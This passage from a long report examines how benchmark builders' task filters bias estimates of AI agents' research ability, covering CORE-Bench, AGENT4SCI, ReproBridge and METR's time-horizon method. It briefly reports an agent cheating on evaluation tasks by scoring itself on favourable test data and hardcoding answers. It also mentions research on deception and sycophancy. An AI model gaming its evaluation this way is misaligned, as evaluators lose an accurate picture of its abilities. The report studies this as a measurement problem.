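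The narrower margin is correct for a claim about those 50 tasks, but the evaluator needs the wider one for a claim about AI research. Even the wider margin assumes that the tasks were drawn at random.

### Why researchers seldom did it

Even Brunswik's followers rarely sampled cases at random. Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 studies of how people make judgements, 74 of them by researchers working in his tradition. Researchers reported drawing real cases at random in only 12 of the 74. Another 42 used invented cases, and 33 of these combined the features factorially. None of the 33 screened out unrealistic combinations, which Brunswik had compared to "a bearded lady at the fringes of reality". Dhami and colleagues also checked 43 textbooks on research methods. Almost all stressed representative samples of participants, but only seven mentioned sampling the test situations.

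This is partly because situations seldom come with a list to sample from. Gigerenzer and colleagues could use official statistics on cities, but there is no similar list of everything a person might need to know. Brunswik conceded that his own size survey had no precisely defined population, and what the student looked at depended on her interests. The choice of population can also change the result, since a person whose confidence is right for large West German cities may be overconfident about villages.

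Another objection is that representative design gives up control over causes. If two features usually occur together, a random sample contains few cases that separate their effects. Brunswik wanted to separate them afterwards with statistical methods such as partial correlation, but Dhami and colleagues note that these methods have problems too. A factorial experiment separates the effects better but supports a narrower conclusion. *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics* (2005) makes this point about economics, where researchers often test theories in abstract settings that support conclusions only about similarly abstract settings.

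The method also takes a lot of work. Brunswik admitted that his survey of one student had taken an "almost inordinate amount of working time", and he thought that fully representative research would require larger projects than any yet done in psychology. He expected researchers to compromise with hybrid designs that sample some features and control others.

### What this would require of AI research tasks

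An evaluator who followed Brunswik would first state the target population, then draw tasks from it at random. How the tasks are drawn affects what their average means. Drawing from a project log gives every task the same chance of selection, while stopping researchers at random moments, as Brunswik's assistant stopped the student, makes a task's chance proportional to the time it takes. With the task lengths assumed earlier for the 1,000-task example, about 91% of the random moments would fall within long tasks, and the average would be the share of working hours, 0.35, instead of the share of tasks, 0.47.

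The evaluator would also leave task features in their natural combinations. If long projects usually have vague goals and no automatic scoring, the long tasks in the test should too. Building 50 tasks for each combination of clean or messy and short or long would work well for measuring how much messiness lowers success. But the average over those 200 tasks would be 0.50 because the builder chose equal numbers, whatever the mix in the company's work. Natural combinations matter within a task too, so the agent should have to define "near-duplicate" for itself, as the researcher did.

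The hardest requirement may be to keep tasks in the sample when they are inconvenient to test. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI projects in science already favour problems that are measurable and rich in data. Under representative design, a task without an answer key stays in the sample and a person grades it. If a task is too secret or too expensive to run, the evaluator records it as missing instead of replacing it with an easier one.

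Suppose an evaluator draws 200 tasks, can run only 170, and finds that the agent completes 85. Its success rate on the full sample must lie between 85 out of 200 (0.43), if it would have failed all the missing tasks, and 115 out of 200 (0.58), if it would have completed them all. This range does not include sampling error. An evaluator who replaced the 30 missing tasks without recording the change would get a single number that looks more precise, but could not calculate the range.

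## What benchmark builders removed, by their own account

Several builders of research benchmarks have published their initial pool of candidates and the rules they used to narrow it. Some also report how many candidates each rule removed. These records are the most direct evidence of which research work the rules exclude.

The table covers six benchmarks. *CORE-Bench* tests whether agents can rerun the code behind scientific papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) gives agents recent AI papers and has them write the code from scratch, and *ReplicationBench* (Ye, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with astrophysics. In *ResearchGym*, agents get a paper's code and data without its central method, and try to beat the older methods. In AGENT4SCI, from *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), they try to improve the best published models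 on scientific problems. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has agents rerun machine-learning experiments from the code their authors released.

| Benchmark | Candidates | Survivors | Main filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | 5,090 code packages on CodeOcean | 90 | Field and language, run under 45 minutes, simple command, labelled and stable results, successful local run |
| PaperBench | Spotlight and oral papers at a 2024 machine-learning conference | 20 | Suitability for replication, an author's help with grading criteria |
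| ReplicationBench | Papers that astrophysicists submitted or the builders found | 20 | Under 6 hours of computing, complete data, numerical results, a cooperating author |
| ResearchGym | 1,387 prominent 2025 conference papers | 90, then 5 | Experiments, public code and data, a small graphics processor, objective grading |
| AGENT4SCI | 497 papers in one conference track | 207, 70, 40, then 10 | Scientific subject, training under 6 hours, open code and data, room to improve |
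| ReproBridge | 742 spotlight papers at a 2026 conference | 241, a random 50, then 36 | Released code, experiments, limited computing, no reliance on closed models |

These records show that the builders excluded some work, but we can't tell from them how large any bias is, because they contain no results for that work. The builders also started from published research, so abandoned projects and most failed experiments were missing before they applied any rules.

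### CORE-Bench's ten criteria

The CORE-Bench builders collected the details of all 5,090 "capsules" (packages of code and data) on CodeOcean. They removed those outside computer science, social science and medicine, and those not in Python or R, which left 1,657. They wanted similar numbers from each field but found too few suitable capsules outside computer science, and ended with 37 papers from computer science, 28 from social science and 25 from medicine.

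Each capsule also had to correspond to a public paper and contain a README, a file of instructions. Some capsules lack a README, but the builders required one because most real papers have one, so this filter was meant to make the task set more like ordinary research.

The other six criteria concern how easily someone can run the code and check the result:

- The code runs in under 45 minutes on CodeOcean's hardware.
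- The capsule is smaller than 10 gigabytes.
- A relatively simple command reproduces the results.
- The output labels its results with figure, table or file names.
- The results vary little between runs.
- The builders could reproduce the results on their own machines.

One capsule that failed the stability test produced a probability of 0.42 on the first run and 0.78 on the second. A researcher who got those results would have to find out why they differed, which might be harder than running the code.

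Choosing CodeOcean probably removed more difficulty than any of the ten criteria. The builders chose it because its capsules were known to reproduce with little effort. Checking an ordinary paper can take a few hours, and they considered this impractical for about a hundred papers from different fields. Papers with missing files or unspecified software versions were therefore mostly absent from the 5,090.

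The hardest level of the benchmark restores some of this difficulty. The agent gets the README but not the file that builds the software environment, so it must install the right libraries and work out the command. However, the builders know that every task has a working setup, while a researcher with an unfamiliar paper doesn't know whether one exists and has to decide when to give up.

### How the other builders chose

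Starace and colleagues chose 20 papers from the spotlight and oral papers at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the ones its reviewers rated most highly. They wanted the set to represent contemporary AI research, and it spans 12 of the conference's topics. Only four of the papers fall under the conference's heading for large language models. An AI company's research would probably have a different mix of topics.

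An author of each paper helped write the criteria for grading it, which took several weeks per paper. Needing an author's help excludes papers whose authors were unwilling or too busy. The authors also clarified vague passages in their papers, which a researcher doing an ordinary replication may have to interpret by guessing. The builders marked some parts of papers as out of scope.

The reproducibility filter affects PaperBench less than it affects CORE-Bench. Agents are not allowed to look at the original code, so a paper does not need a repository that runs. The builders found that the authors' code often had bugs or did not cover the whole paper.

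ReplicationBench requires that a paper's main results take less than six hours to compute on an ordinary workstation with one graphics processor. When a few of a paper's results needed computationally intensive simulations, its authors supplied the intermediate data and Ye and colleagues narrowed the tasks to match. The team also excluded papers whose contribution included a new way of collecting data. They chose astrophysics partly because its researchers work mostly on computers and have strong habits of sharing code and data. An extension adds 11 papers whose authors used a system that regenerates the results whenever it rebuilds the paper.

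The ResearchGym builders used a language model to extract facts about 1,387 papers, checked 100 of the extractions by hand, then filtered the papers based on the results. They dropped surveys, theory and other work without experiments, papers without public code or data, and anything that needed more than 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. This left 90 papers, from which they chose five by hand, looking for objective grading, scope for new ideas, realistic running times and variety.

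AGENT4SCI's record most clearly shows which rules removed the most. It started with 497 papers from the datasets and benchmarks track of NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference. The first step removed 290, mostly papers about AI itself, because the builders wanted problems from the sciences. The record is therefore only indirect evidence about AI R&D, although the later filters would apply there too.

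The builders then scored the remaining 207 papers on seven criteria. Only 43% met the requirement that the baseline model train within six hours on one H200, a high-end AI chip. The next hardest criterion, met by 53%, required validation data similar enough to the test data for an agent to tell whether its changes were helping. Seventy papers seemed to meet all seven criteria, but human reviewers rejected 30 of these, mostly for the same two reasons. Another 60 papers met six of the seven.

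The last step, which cut 40 papers to 10, relied more on judgement. Nine of the rejected papers turned out to be about AI, and nine had tasks that the reviewers considered too narrow or peripheral. The rest were rejected either for faults, such as missing training code, undefined targets or results that the builders could not reproduce, or because they would have made the set less varied. The builders added ten benchmarks from other sources, for a total of 20. They stress that most of the rejected papers were good work that did not suit their test.

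### What ReproBridge's random draw can fix

ReproBridge is the only one of the six whose builders drew papers at random. They started with 742 spotlight papers from ICML 2026 and found 241 that had code and were not purely theoretical. They drew 50 of these and excluded 14: six for missing code or other materials, four for computing cost, and four for relying on closed commercial models.

The draw stops the builders from favouring papers that look tidy or familiar. It also allows an estimate of how many of the 241 papers in the pool would pass the later rules. Since 36 of the 50 drawn did, about 174 of the 241 probably would, with a 95% range of roughly 146 to 200. So about a quarter of the conference's spotlight papers would pass every filter.

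Drawing papers at random does not correct for the 501 that the builders removed beforehand. Some of those were pure theory, with no experiment to rerun, so their absence matters little for a claim about running experiments. Others reported experiments but did not release code, and a random sample of the remaining 241 papers contains no information about them. The draw also does not correct for the 14 papers that the builders excluded afterwards, although the published list shows which ones they were.

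The builders then removed individual tasks. The 36 papers contained 1,463 results they wanted to use, each a number in a main table. Under the protocol, five people tried to reproduce each result on separate servers, with help from coding agents. The builders kept 1,029 results whose published value was consistent with the five new ones.

| Outcome of the human check | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
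| Consistent with the published value (kept) | 1,029 | 70.3% |
| Ran, but gave a different value | 183 | 12.5% |
| Blocked by missing materials, software conflicts or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

Readers can use these published counts to work out how much the last cut could change an agent's score. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of the 1,029 kept tasks, or 926. Its success rate over all 1,463 would be 63% if it failed every dropped task and 93% if it completed them all. The true rate is probably closer to the bottom of this range, because people with coding agents could not match the published results on the dropped tasks.

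Success is hard to define for the 183 results that came out differently, because the people may have run the experiment correctly and the published number may be wrong. An agent that discovered this would have done good research, but a test that used the published number as its answer key would mark it as a failure. ReproBridge says that its success rates do not apply to the conference as a whole.

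### Work that does not reproduce

The reproducibility filter removes a lot of research. CORE-Bench lists 19 earlier studies of whether published results could be reproduced when code and data were available. The failure rate ranged from 18% to 95%, with a median of 48%. The table shows the four studies closest to AI research and the two with the lowest and highest failure rates.

| Field | Checked | Failed | Failure rate |
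|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, 2022 reproducibility challenge | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Machine learning, a 2019 study | 255 | 82 | 32% |
| Natural language processing | 549 | 472 | 86% |
| Computer systems | 601 | 311 | 52% |
| Medicine | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| Geosciences | 41 | 39 | 95% |

These studies did not all define failure the same way, so the differences between fields may partly reflect how strict the checkers were. Even so, a filter that keeps only reproducible papers probably excludes about a third of published machine-learning papers with code, and more in some neighbouring fields. In ReproBridge's human check of recent work, a similar share of results failed (30%, or 25% without those that failed only for lack of computing or access).

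Published papers may be a poor guide to the rate inside an AI company. Researchers there can ask the colleague who wrote the code, which should help, but in the 2022 challenge the teams could not fully reproduce 6 of the 28 papers even after corresponding with the authors. Internal experiments also change quickly and have no outside readers, so they may be less well documented than published papers.

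The work removed includes repairing old code, tracing unstable results and deciding whether a discrepancy is one's own mistake or the original author's. Some faults are easy to miss. In one paper that ReproBridge kept, the released code gave all 10,000 validation images the same label without producing an error. Another paper's stated learning rate differed from the one in its code by a factor of ten. An automated search for such contradictions between papers and their code found 238, although nobody has checked them all by hand.

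Agents might do worse on this work because they often get no clear sign that they have finished. For example, a program can run without crashing and still print a plausible wrong number. But many failures to reproduce a result come from ordinary software conflicts, which an agent can try to fix with dozens of quick attempts. Other results can't be reproduced by anyone because the data no longer exist. Excluding those would not bias an estimate of how often agents can reproduce results that are reproducible.

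### Long and expensive runs

Computing limits differ greatly between benchmarks. CORE-Bench allows a run of 45 minutes, and AGENT4SCI allows six hours of training on one chip. ReproBridge excludes a paper if more than half of its main experiments each need over 100 hours on an H100 chip or more than one machine with eight of them. Even this limit is small by the standards of large AI companies. A three-week training run on a single eight-chip machine uses 4,032 chip-hours, about 40 times the 100-hour limit.

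ReproBridge's list of excluded papers includes four that it dropped mainly because of computing cost, all about training or aligning language models. One proposed a way to train them with very low-precision numbers. Four papers are too few to measure a pattern, and the benchmark kept some other work on training language models. But such exclusions are to be expected, since experiments on language models are among the most expensive in the field, and they are also central to the work of AI companies.

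The rule against closed models similarly affects research on agents, the subject of three of the four papers it removed. Those three covered using agents to rank items, writing prompts for groups of agents, and having agents design indoor scenes. Research on building better agents often relies on commercial models, and an AI company can use its own models without restriction.

The computing filter also removes activities that exist only at scale, such as keeping thousands of chips working together or deciding whether to stop a training run after nine days. Neither arises in a 45-minute run. Researchers use small experiments to predict how a method will behave in a model too expensive to train twice, and a benchmark with only small experiments cannot be used to test those predictions.

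Success may differ between short and long runs because short runs let an agent learn from its mistakes. In AGENT4SCI, each agent had eight chips for 12 hours, and some of the models took only minutes to train. One agent typically ran more than a hundred experiments. An agent with enough computing for only one large run could not make up for weak judgement by trying many alternatives, so it would have to choose well before starting.

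However, a task can take a long time to run without being difficult. METR found that agents fail more often on tasks that take a person longer, whereas these filters remove tasks that take a machine longer. A person may need no more time to start a three-week training run than a three-hour one. If the code is the same and nothing goes wrong, an agent should be about as likely to succeed at either. These filters should matter most where a long run requires repeated decisions or special engineering.

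### Clean data

Benchmark builders remove data problems by choosing papers that have few of them and by fixing the rest. ReplicationBench requires a complete dataset for each paper, and its builders download the data in advance to spare agents what they call "uninteresting technical hurdles". ResearchGym supplies working data loaders and a prepared software environment. AGENT4SCI's builders reproduced every published baseline, repaired the split between training and test data where necessary, and wrote missing training code.

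This leaves out much of the work of finding data, getting permission to use it, reconciling different formats and deciding which records to trust. It also leaves out collecting new data, which for an AI company might mean hiring people to compare a model's answers. Mistakes in this work can go unnoticed until much later. If an agent discards the wrong documents from a training set, for example, the model will still train and may perform only slightly worse.

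Repairing the data can also make a task harder. One of AGENT4SCI's sources, a benchmark for forecasting carbon in forests, had used its test data to choose between versions of the model. Zhong and colleagues set aside part of the training data for this instead. The published method's error rose from 0.571 to 0.604, probably because the original procedure had understated the error and the new one left less data for training.

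In another of Zhong and colleagues' sources, the task is to outline terraced fields in satellite images. For licensing reasons, the released test set has no images from five countries, which leaves it 89.8% complete. The missing regions contain the most difficult terrain. Their version of the published method scored 69.87, compared with 57.16 in the original paper, and they estimate that leaving out these regions raised the score by about ten points.

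This example is useful because nobody was trying to make the test easier. The images were filtered by licence, which happened to remove hard cases. But the ten-point estimate is uncertain. If the score were a simple average over images, removing the missing tenth could have raised it by at most about seven points, even if the method had scored zero on all of them. The actual measure compares areas and can change by more than that. Zhong and colleagues also had to write their own training code for this task, which may explain some of the difference. The example covers one model's score on one dataset, so it cannot show how much clean data raises agents' success at research in general.

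### An audit of 43 benchmarks

In their audit, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one behind ReproBridge, looked for gaps across many benchmarks at once by comparing the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks to the O\*NET catalogue.

The researchers arranged the catalogue into two trees. One covers areas of work, from 23 broad job families down to individual tasks. The other covers skills, from four general categories down to 41 activities such as getting information or working with computers. A language model read each benchmark task and assigned it to every matching branch. To save money, the researchers took tasks from large benchmarks in batches of five until new batches added little, which left 10,288 tasks to analyse. On a sample of 90, the model's agreement with two human annotators was about 90% for both trees.

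Together the benchmarks cover 56.5% of the tree of work areas and 85.4% of the tree of skills, but these figures make the coverage look broader than it is, because one task is enough to cover a branch. Most of the tasks are in the computer and mathematical family, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Legal work is 70% digital but makes up only 0.3% of the benchmark examples, and architecture and engineering work is 71% digital but makes up 0.7%. The benchmarks also concentrate on two skills, getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people.

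CORE-Bench is the only one of this section's six benchmarks in the audit. Its 45 test tasks cover 13.0% of the job families and two of the 41 skills (4.9%), the lowest share of skills among all 43 benchmarks. It covers so few skills mainly because all its tasks have the same form. Its small size does not fully explain the result, because GDPval has only 220 professional tasks but covers 58.5% of the skills, more than some benchmarks with thousands of tasks.

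The audit has limited relevance to AI R&D because O\*NET's categories are too broad to separate the tasks of AI researchers. It also compares benchmarks with national employment, and a benchmark for AI research doesn't need to reflect how many people work in other occupations, such as law. Its most relevant finding is that agent benchmarks in general poorly cover skills such as persuading colleagues, allocating resources and coordinating a team. AI research also requires these skills, mostly in the "decide" and "communicate" phases of Epoch AI's list, and the benchmarks used to evaluate it are unlikely to cover them any better.

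### The builders' defence

Benchmark builders filter tasks so that the tasks are clear, agents can reach the top score, and testing is affordable. These are good reasons to filter when a benchmark is meant to compare agents or find their weaknesses, but weaker ones when its score is used to estimate how much research an agent can do.

The case for clear tasks has some experimental support. Before building AGENT4SCI, Zhong and colleagues gave an agent 12 tasks with the original code and data. It cheated badly on five, for example by scoring itself on a favourable part of the test data or writing the final answers directly into the code. The researchers attribute this partly to unclear metrics and missing data splits, which let an agent choose whatever gave the best score. When they ran the cleaned tasks, their automated auditors found no cheating.

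But they had also hidden the test data and given the scoring to a separate agent. These changes could have prevented much of the cheating even if the tasks had stayed messy. The experiment therefore supports protecting the scoring from the agent being tested, but does not show that the tested agent's own materials must be clean.

Wanting the top score to be reachable is a good reason to exclude tasks with no correct answer. But the CORE-Bench builders also wanted high accuracy to be attainable "given the current state of agent development". That means selecting tasks partly by how likely agents are to succeed, which produces bias. This was reasonable in 2024, when the best agent solved about a fifth of the hardest tasks. Agents now solve nearly all of them, so there is no longer a reason to keep the test within the reach of weaker systems.

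Like METR, the AGENT4SCI builders also filtered in the opposite direction. They excluded problems that were already almost solved, requiring that the best published model leave meaningful room for improvement.

Cost and time are the hardest constraints to avoid. Starace and colleagues estimate that one 12-hour attempt at a PaperBench paper costs about $400, or $8,000 for all 20, plus $66 per paper for automated grading. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. The CORE-Bench builders calculated that running their tasks one after another would take more than 20 days, but running them in parallel reduced this to about two hours.

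Such costs justify a small task set, but the builder does not have to fill it with cheap tasks. A builder who can afford 20 papers could draw them at random from a wider pool, as ReproBridge's builders did with 50, and run the expensive ones fewer times. This would make the estimate less precise but less biased. A university group still could not afford a three-week run on a large cluster, so it would have to record some tasks as missing.

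The builders differ in how far their claims go beyond what their task selection supports. Zhong and colleagues use AGENT4SCI to study what agents do on each problem, and advise against ranking agents by their average scores. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that PaperBench does not capture every aspect of real research. But they also propose it as a measure for the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including the part of Google DeepMind's policy that covers machine-learning R&D. For that purpose, the relevant work is that of an AI company, which may differ considerably from 20 published papers that agents attempted with a single graphics processor.

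## The same AI systems on more and less filtered tasks

Measuring how a filter affects a score requires running the same AI system on tasks that pass the filter and tasks that don't. A few groups have done this, although most were trying to answer a different question.

### Missing setup files and vague bug reports

CORE-Bench has three levels that use the same papers. On the easiest, the agent gets the output of the code and only has to read it. On the middle level, it gets the code and a file that builds a working software environment. On the hardest, it must build the environment itself. The best agent of 2024, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, scored 60.0%, 57.8% and 21.5%. Its score fell by about 2 percentage points when it had to run the code, and by another 36 when it also had to build the environment.

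Agents have since closed this gap. On Nadgir and colleagues' corrected version of the hardest level, the best agent solves all 39 tasks, so a setup file could not raise its score. A benchmark that supplied setup files would have overstated the 2024 agent's success by 36 points, but would hardly overstate that of today's best agent. A gap measured with an old agent is therefore a poor estimate of the gap for a new one.

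Thais and colleagues (2026) note that results on CORE-Bench and ReplicationBench contradict each other. Agents have nearly solved CORE-Bench, but Ye and colleagues reported in 2025 that even the best models scored under 20% on ReplicationBench. However, agents rerun existing code on CORE-Bench, while on ReplicationBench they write the analysis from a paper's description. The subjects and the models differ too, so comparing the results cannot show how much each difference affects the scores.

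Software engineering provides another early comparison. SWE-bench consists of 2,294 problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the agent reads a bug report or feature request and changes the code, which a program then tests. In *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), OpenAI described how 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of these problems. The review removed 68.3% of them, and OpenAI chose 500 of the rest. GPT-4o solved 16% of the original problems and 33.2% of the 500.

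If the 500 are typical of the problems that passed review, these figures imply that GPT-4o solved only about 8% of those that failed it. OpenAI attributed the difference to impossible tasks. The reviewers had flagged 61.1% of the problems for tests that might reject a correct solution, and 38.3% for descriptions that left out important information. Scores also rose among problems of similar estimated difficulty, as expected if the review removed impossible problems rather than hard ones.

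But a vague bug report is impossible to resolve only for an agent that cannot ask what it means. Programmers often get such reports and ask the sender to clarify. The review also removed a disproportionate share of the long problems. The reviewers thought that about 22% of the original problems would take an engineer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of the 500 that were kept. As estimates of GPT-4o's success at real programming work, 16% is therefore too low, because broken tests caused some of the failures, and 33.2% is probably too high, because the review removed vague and long problems. OpenAI abandoned the 500 problems in 2026 because answers had leaked and some tests were still faulty.

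### How METR calculates a time horizon

The most detailed comparisons come from METR's work on time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password. Another 97 covered software, security, machine learning and general reasoning, and take between a minute and about 30 hours. The last seven were machine-learning research tasks of eight hours each. METR raised the total to 228 in January 2026. A program scores all the tasks.

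METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the task as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions as the agent. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so attempts of one, two and four hours give a human time of two hours. For some tasks it has no reliable human times, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that an expert set the human time for 29% of the 228 tasks.

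METR then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. A more capable agent has a higher α, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The left side is the log odds of success, which is zero when p is one half, so the 50% time horizon is the t at which β × log₂(t) equals α. That gives t = 2^(α/β).

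If α is 4.2 and β is 0.6, the 50% horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. The curve predicts 86% success on tasks of 16 minutes and 24% on tasks of eight hours. It reaches 80% at about 26 minutes, roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. METR found a similar ratio in its original data.

The last step is to plot each model's horizon against its release date. In March 2025, METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and may have grown faster in 2024.

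### Each population of tasks has its own horizon

Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon more exactly, as the task length at which an agent's average success rate is 50% on tasks drawn from a given distribution. An agent's horizon therefore depends on the distribution of tasks, as its average score does.

Using a horizon instead of an average score does remove one kind of selection bias. If a filter drops long tasks and nothing else, the average score rises, but success at each remaining length stays the same, and so should the curve. For any other filter, the covariance formula still applies among tasks of the same length:

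bias at length t = Cov(p, S | t) / P(S = 1 | t)

If messy two-hour tasks are harder for the agent than clean ones, filtering out messy tasks raises its measured success rate on two-hour tasks and lengthens its estimated time horizon.

This bias could be large, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty. METR's example is a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeded half the time on that last third. A filter that dropped the tasks it always failed would raise its success rate from 50% to 75%. If β is 0.6 and the log odds of success rise by the same amount at every task length, its horizon would increase to about eight hours.

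Nguyen and Fithian also question METR's assumption that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. When they analysed the results of 26 AI systems without that assumption, difficulty barely changed for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their method predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the standard method on all 12 measures they used. It substantially changed the estimated horizons of several models that METR had placed between 2 and 15 minutes, but hardly affected those of the strongest models.

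Nobody knows whether the flat stretch comes from programming work in general or from the particular tasks METR built. If there is another flat stretch among tasks that take a week or a month, horizons could jump there even if the agents improve only a little.

METR's weighting of the tasks also affects what the curve describes. The 228 tasks belong to 79 families of similar tasks, such as making crossword puzzles of different sizes. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of nine counts as much as three unrelated tasks. The curve would describe a randomly drawn task if all tasks had equal weight, or a randomly drawn family if all families did. METR's compromise keeps large families from dominating, but the weights don't reflect how often programmers or researchers do each kind of task.

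Nguyen and Fithian list representative tasks as a condition for horizons to be meaningful. They assume this condition holds, without testing it, so that they can study the shape of the curve.

### Messiness ratings

In the original paper, METR tested one part of that condition by scoring its longer tasks for messiness, counting how many of 16 factors, such as novelty, applied to each task. Among tasks of the same length, the success rate was roughly 8% lower for each extra point.

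Success rose at a similar pace in the messier and cleaner halves of the task set, and METR found no sign of a plateau in the messier half. The formula for the curve shows how messiness can lower success without slowing improvement. Suppose messiness always lowers the log odds by 1.2. Success on tasks at the agent's horizon then falls from 50% to 23%. With β at 0.6, the horizon for messy tasks is a quarter of the horizon for clean ones. If the clean horizon doubles every four months, the messy one does too, eight months behind.

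The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Even the "messier" half of the tasks was therefore cleaner than most research, so the similar trends are weak evidence about work messier than anything in the set.

The ratings are also old. METR used 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025. Since then, companies have trained models much more heavily on tasks with checkable answers. METR pointed out in January that this makes it hard to build gradable tasks that don't overestimate real-world performance. If this training helps less with messy work, the performance gap between clean and messy tasks could have grown since.

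Some evidence supports this concern. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, where models work without external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. However, the fourth measure had only about a year of data from before the change, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration there.

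### Whose hours?

In another check, METR took a small set of issues from its internal code and timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors on them. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' results on these issues were compatible with their time horizons if METR used the contractors' times, but the horizons would have been too optimistic if it used the maintainers' times.

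*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* attributes much of this kind of difference to context, such as knowing what caused similar bugs in the past. New contractors and AI agents both have to work this out. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire could finish in two hours. At the ratios METR found, a maintainer would finish the same task in 7 to 24 minutes.

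The difference matters for claims about AI companies, whose researchers usually know their own code well. A horizon measured in contractor hours could be 5 to 18 times as long as one measured in those researchers' hours. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals about 9 to 17 months of progress. But the range comes from a handful of issues in one organisation's code, and the ratio should be smaller on a new project, where nobody has much context.

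### What critics have found in the numbers

Forecasters use time horizons to predict when AI systems will be able to do very long projects. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Errors in the human completion times could therefore affect these forecasts as well as the horizons of current models.

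*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, since a person giving up after six hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

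These results support METR's view that the trend is more reliable than the level. However, METR may have assigned stronger people to harder tasks. Their faster times would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are, which would understate growth. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data and asked METR to release it.

Time horizon estimates also become less precise as agents approach the limit of the task set. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, warned against taking the number literally, but also revised a January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year because it already looked much too low. METR has since warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the 228 tasks.

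The investor and author Ramez Naam makes a more radical criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares METR-style horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes long at Google. The METR-style estimates for the same models are about nine and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long.

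These ratios do not isolate the effect of filtering. Naam inferred the nine-hour and six-hour figures from each model's position on an index that combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. The human times may also refer to different people. If the companies' figures are for staff who know the code, that familiarity alone should produce a difference of 5 to 18 times. Dividing Naam's ratio of 33 for OpenAI by those numbers leaves a factor of about 2 to 7, which is still substantial.

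In a more direct test, Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index. This shows that a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short at ordinary research work. The result does not show whether the models missed the standard narrowly or completely.

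### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR published results from a new set of tasks meant to fix some of these problems. The set includes open-ended tasks and much longer tasks than before.

On the checkable tasks, agents are still improving exponentially. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can finish is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

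However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and errors in them could affect the trend if they increase with task length. Suppose the estimates are right for one-hour tasks but twice too long for 40-hour tasks. An apparent rise from one hour to 40 would then be a rise from one hour to 20, and a doubling time of 3.6 months would become about 4.4 months, which is still very fast improvement.

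Models did worse in METR's tests on tasks that require judgement. None of the evaluations they designed was good enough for METR to use in its own research. METR rated the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier was "clearly below the bar". In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America.

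Designing evaluations is close to METR's daily work, so this result is more relevant to AI R&D than most benchmark scores. The agent has to make choices that a test builder usually makes for it, such as what to measure and how. But METR has only a few such tasks, partly because a person has to read and judge every attempt. The ratings also do not convert into hours. Models clearly improved over the year, but nobody knows whether they improved faster or slower than they did on coding.

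The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, acknowledged that such tasks are much harder to study and especially to quantify. As the new tasks get longer and more open-ended, METR has to rely more on estimated times and human judgement, which its original method largely avoided.

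### Ten measurable failures and 92 pairs of proposals

Two August 2026 studies on AI safety research show how much the choice of task can change a comparison between AI systems and researchers.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. The agents had to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

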